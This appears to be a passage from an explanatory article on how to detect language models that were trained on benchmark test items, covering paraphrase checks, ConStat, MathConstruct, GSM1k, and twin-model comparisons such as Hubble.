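Rewording a test is a good way to detect a model that has only memorised the text. The small models that Schaeffer's team trained on many copies of the MATH test could solve almost none of its problems once the wording changed. Stronger models can learn more from a leaked question than its wording, so their scores may not drop when it is reworded.

Training on paraphrases of a test can raise a model's score even on a version meant to reveal dependence on wording. In an experiment aimed at making models more reliable, Dong's team wrote extra variants of the IFEval prompts, removed any that exactly matched a prompt in IFEval++, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest. Its score for passing all ten versions of a prompt rose steadily and exceeded 45% after 200 training steps. The same amount of training on a general set of instructions lowered the score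 slightly.

The same could happen by accident. Soofi S was trained on paraphrases of GPQA questions in two languages, so there is little reason to expect another paraphrase to lower its score. Even new questions of the same type may not reveal contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR's murder mysteries, it improved just as much on the other half.

Changing the meaning of the items can help show whether a model was trained on the test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) trained models that read images on a paraphrased version of RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs, which raised their scores on the original. It then tested them on items with a changed meaning. One of the models, LLaVA, scored 44.2% on the original and 52.0% on the changed items when it had trained on neither. The changed items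 were therefore easier for a model that had not seen the test, so difficulty would be unlikely to explain a drop. The method detected the contaminated models even when they had trained only on paraphrases.

### Comparing a model's drop with other models' drops

*ConStat* (2024) allows for the possibility that rewording also changes the score of a model that was not trained on the test. It uses a group of reference models to estimate how much scores normally change between two versions of a test. If models that score 80% on the original typically score 75% on the reworded version, and one scores 65%, only the ten points beyond the usual drop need a special explanation.

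ConStat makes this comparison with paraphrases, with new questions, and with a different test of the same skill, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K. A model that falls behind on paraphrases has probably learned the wording. If it keeps up on paraphrases but falls behind on new questions, it has probably learned the specific questions in the test. If it falls behind only on the other test, it may have learned features peculiar to the benchmark. In trials with deliberately contaminated models, ConStat detected and measured contamination better than earlier methods. It is less reliable if most of the reference models have also trained on the test, because their normal drop then already includes the effect of contamination.

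Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this approach to check their own benchmark, *MathConstruct*, which has 121 problems from mathematics competitions. Solving each problem means constructing an object with certain properties, such as a 10 × 10 matrix with zeros on its diagonal. GPT-4o reworded the problems, and 12 models attempted both versions. Each model's two scores were very similar, except for those of OpenAI's o1-mini, which differed by 4.0 ± 3.6 points. The researchers took this as a sign that o1-mini might do slightly worse in practice than on the benchmark.

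The ± 3.6 is two standard errors, so the deviation is 2.2 standard errors from zero. For a single model, chance would produce a deviation at least that large about 2.6% of the time, which counts as significant at the usual 5% threshold. But the team tested 12 models, and if rewording had no effect on any of them, at least one would still deviate that much about 27% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it from 5% to about 0.4%, so o1-mini's result is no longer significant.

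The check is reassuring but not very sensitive. It left out o1 and o3-mini, the two strongest models in the main results, and seven of the remaining 12 had scored below 8% there. A model that solves 4% of the problems can drop by at most four percentage points. The team had also modified many of the competition problems before GPT-4o reworded them, so the wording of both versions might have been unfamiliar to a model that had memorised the competition's own text.

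MathConstruct also has variations with different numbers, such as a 12 × 12 matrix. On these, o1-mini averaged 26.9%, but it solved every variation of only 11.6% of the problems. Treating that 15-point gap as a sign of memorisation would make the problem look much worse than the rewording check does, and much of the difference would come from how the scores are calculated.

### GSM1k

A researcher can also replace the questions instead of rewording them, but the new questions must be as hard as the old ones. The comparison of IFEval with IFBench was weak because it did not meet this condition. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care than most to match the difficulty. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies human-written training data, and made GSM1k, a private counterpart of GSM8K.

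Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from language models. A second person solved each new problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team also removed problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

The team then checked how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that the tests are about equally hard, but 14 people are too few to rule out a difference of 10% in either direction. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were released before GSM8K or trained on older data, also did about equally well on both tests, but this is weak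 evidence because both models are poor at such problems.

The models with the largest drops scored up to eight percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. In the 2024 preprint, Phi-2 scored 56.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on GSM1k, and Llama 2 70B scored 53.8% and 51.6%. Each test has over 1,200 problems, so chance typically moves such a gap by about two points. Phi-2's gap of 7.4 points is therefore clearly real, but Llama's gap of 2.2 points may be due to chance. Phi-2 still solved about half of the GSM1k problems, which it could not have seen in training.

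The lack of a gap doesn't prove that the leading models' training data was free of test problems. Zhang's team thought it more likely that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

The team also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models with a larger gap tended to assign it a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had almost no gap, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation.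 Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) treats a newly written counterpart like GSM1k as only an approximate control, because it would have to match the original test in every way that matters. For example, GSM8K has official practice problems that developers may use. A model trained on those could pick up habits of phrasing that GSM1k's writers didn't copy, and it would then score higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k without having trained on the test questions.

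GSM1k is now mostly of historical interest. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024, and Scale AI committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025. Developers can train on a private test too once it becomes public.

### Unseen questions and twin models

A tester can separate contamination from sensitivity to wording by applying the same rewording method to questions that the model cannot have seen. Suppose a model's score drops eight points when a program rewords a public test, and six when the same program rewords new, private questions of the same kind. Sensitivity to wording then accounts for six of the eight points, and contamination may explain the other two.

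The private questions have to resemble the public ones. Braun cites research on tests for detecting training data in which the "seen" texts were older than the "unseen" ones, so a program could tell the two groups apart by topic and style without using the language model. Similarly, if the private questions are about newer subjects or have longer sentences, rewording may affect them differently whether or not the model was trained on the public ones.

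The most reliable method is to choose at random which items go into the training data and then train the model. Braun considers this the only exact way to make seen and unseen items comparable. A developer can also train two models that differ only in whether their training data included test items. If both lose six points after rewording, the rewording itself caused the drop. If the model trained on test items loses 11 points and the other loses six, contamination explains the extra five.

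The Hubble models are twins of this kind. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) describes pairs of models that had the same training, except that one of each pair also received items from five benchmarks. Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The paper treats the clean twin's answers as the true performance and checks whether statistical corrections can recover it from contaminated scores. *Hubble* (2025) also uses the clean models to check methods for detecting training data. The clean models were trained on neither the added items nor the ones left out, so a method that can tell the two groups apart better than chance on these models is picking up a difference between the texts. Rewording tests could be checked in the same way.

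Comparing a model before and after training can overstate the effect of contamination, because ordinary training also raises scores. Spiesberger's team trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on ordinary data and another on a mixture that included rewritten MuSR stories. On mysteries outside the training data, the first copy improved by 7.8 points and the second finished 9.9 points above it. Without the first copy, the second's entire 17.7-point gain would have looked like the effect of contamination. Nobody outside Alibaba knows whether Qwen3-8B had already been trained on MuSR, but any earlier exposure affected both copies because they started from the same model.

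Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPQA Diamond and five mathematics tests. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus all six tests with solutions, each included three times. The published averages imply that the clean copy scored 41.7% on GPQA Diamond and the contaminated one 59.1%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored only 50.9%. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the first two copies both scored 77.5%, so even a fair comparison can show no gain on a test that a model has trained on.

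Outsiders can't train an otherwise identical copy of a finished commercial model without the test data. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a benchmark score also report a related control test, because a gain on the benchmark without one on the control suggests that the model has learned something specific to the benchmark. The control must be easy enough for the model to score well above chance. Olmo 3 did not do so on True Detective, their control for MuSR.
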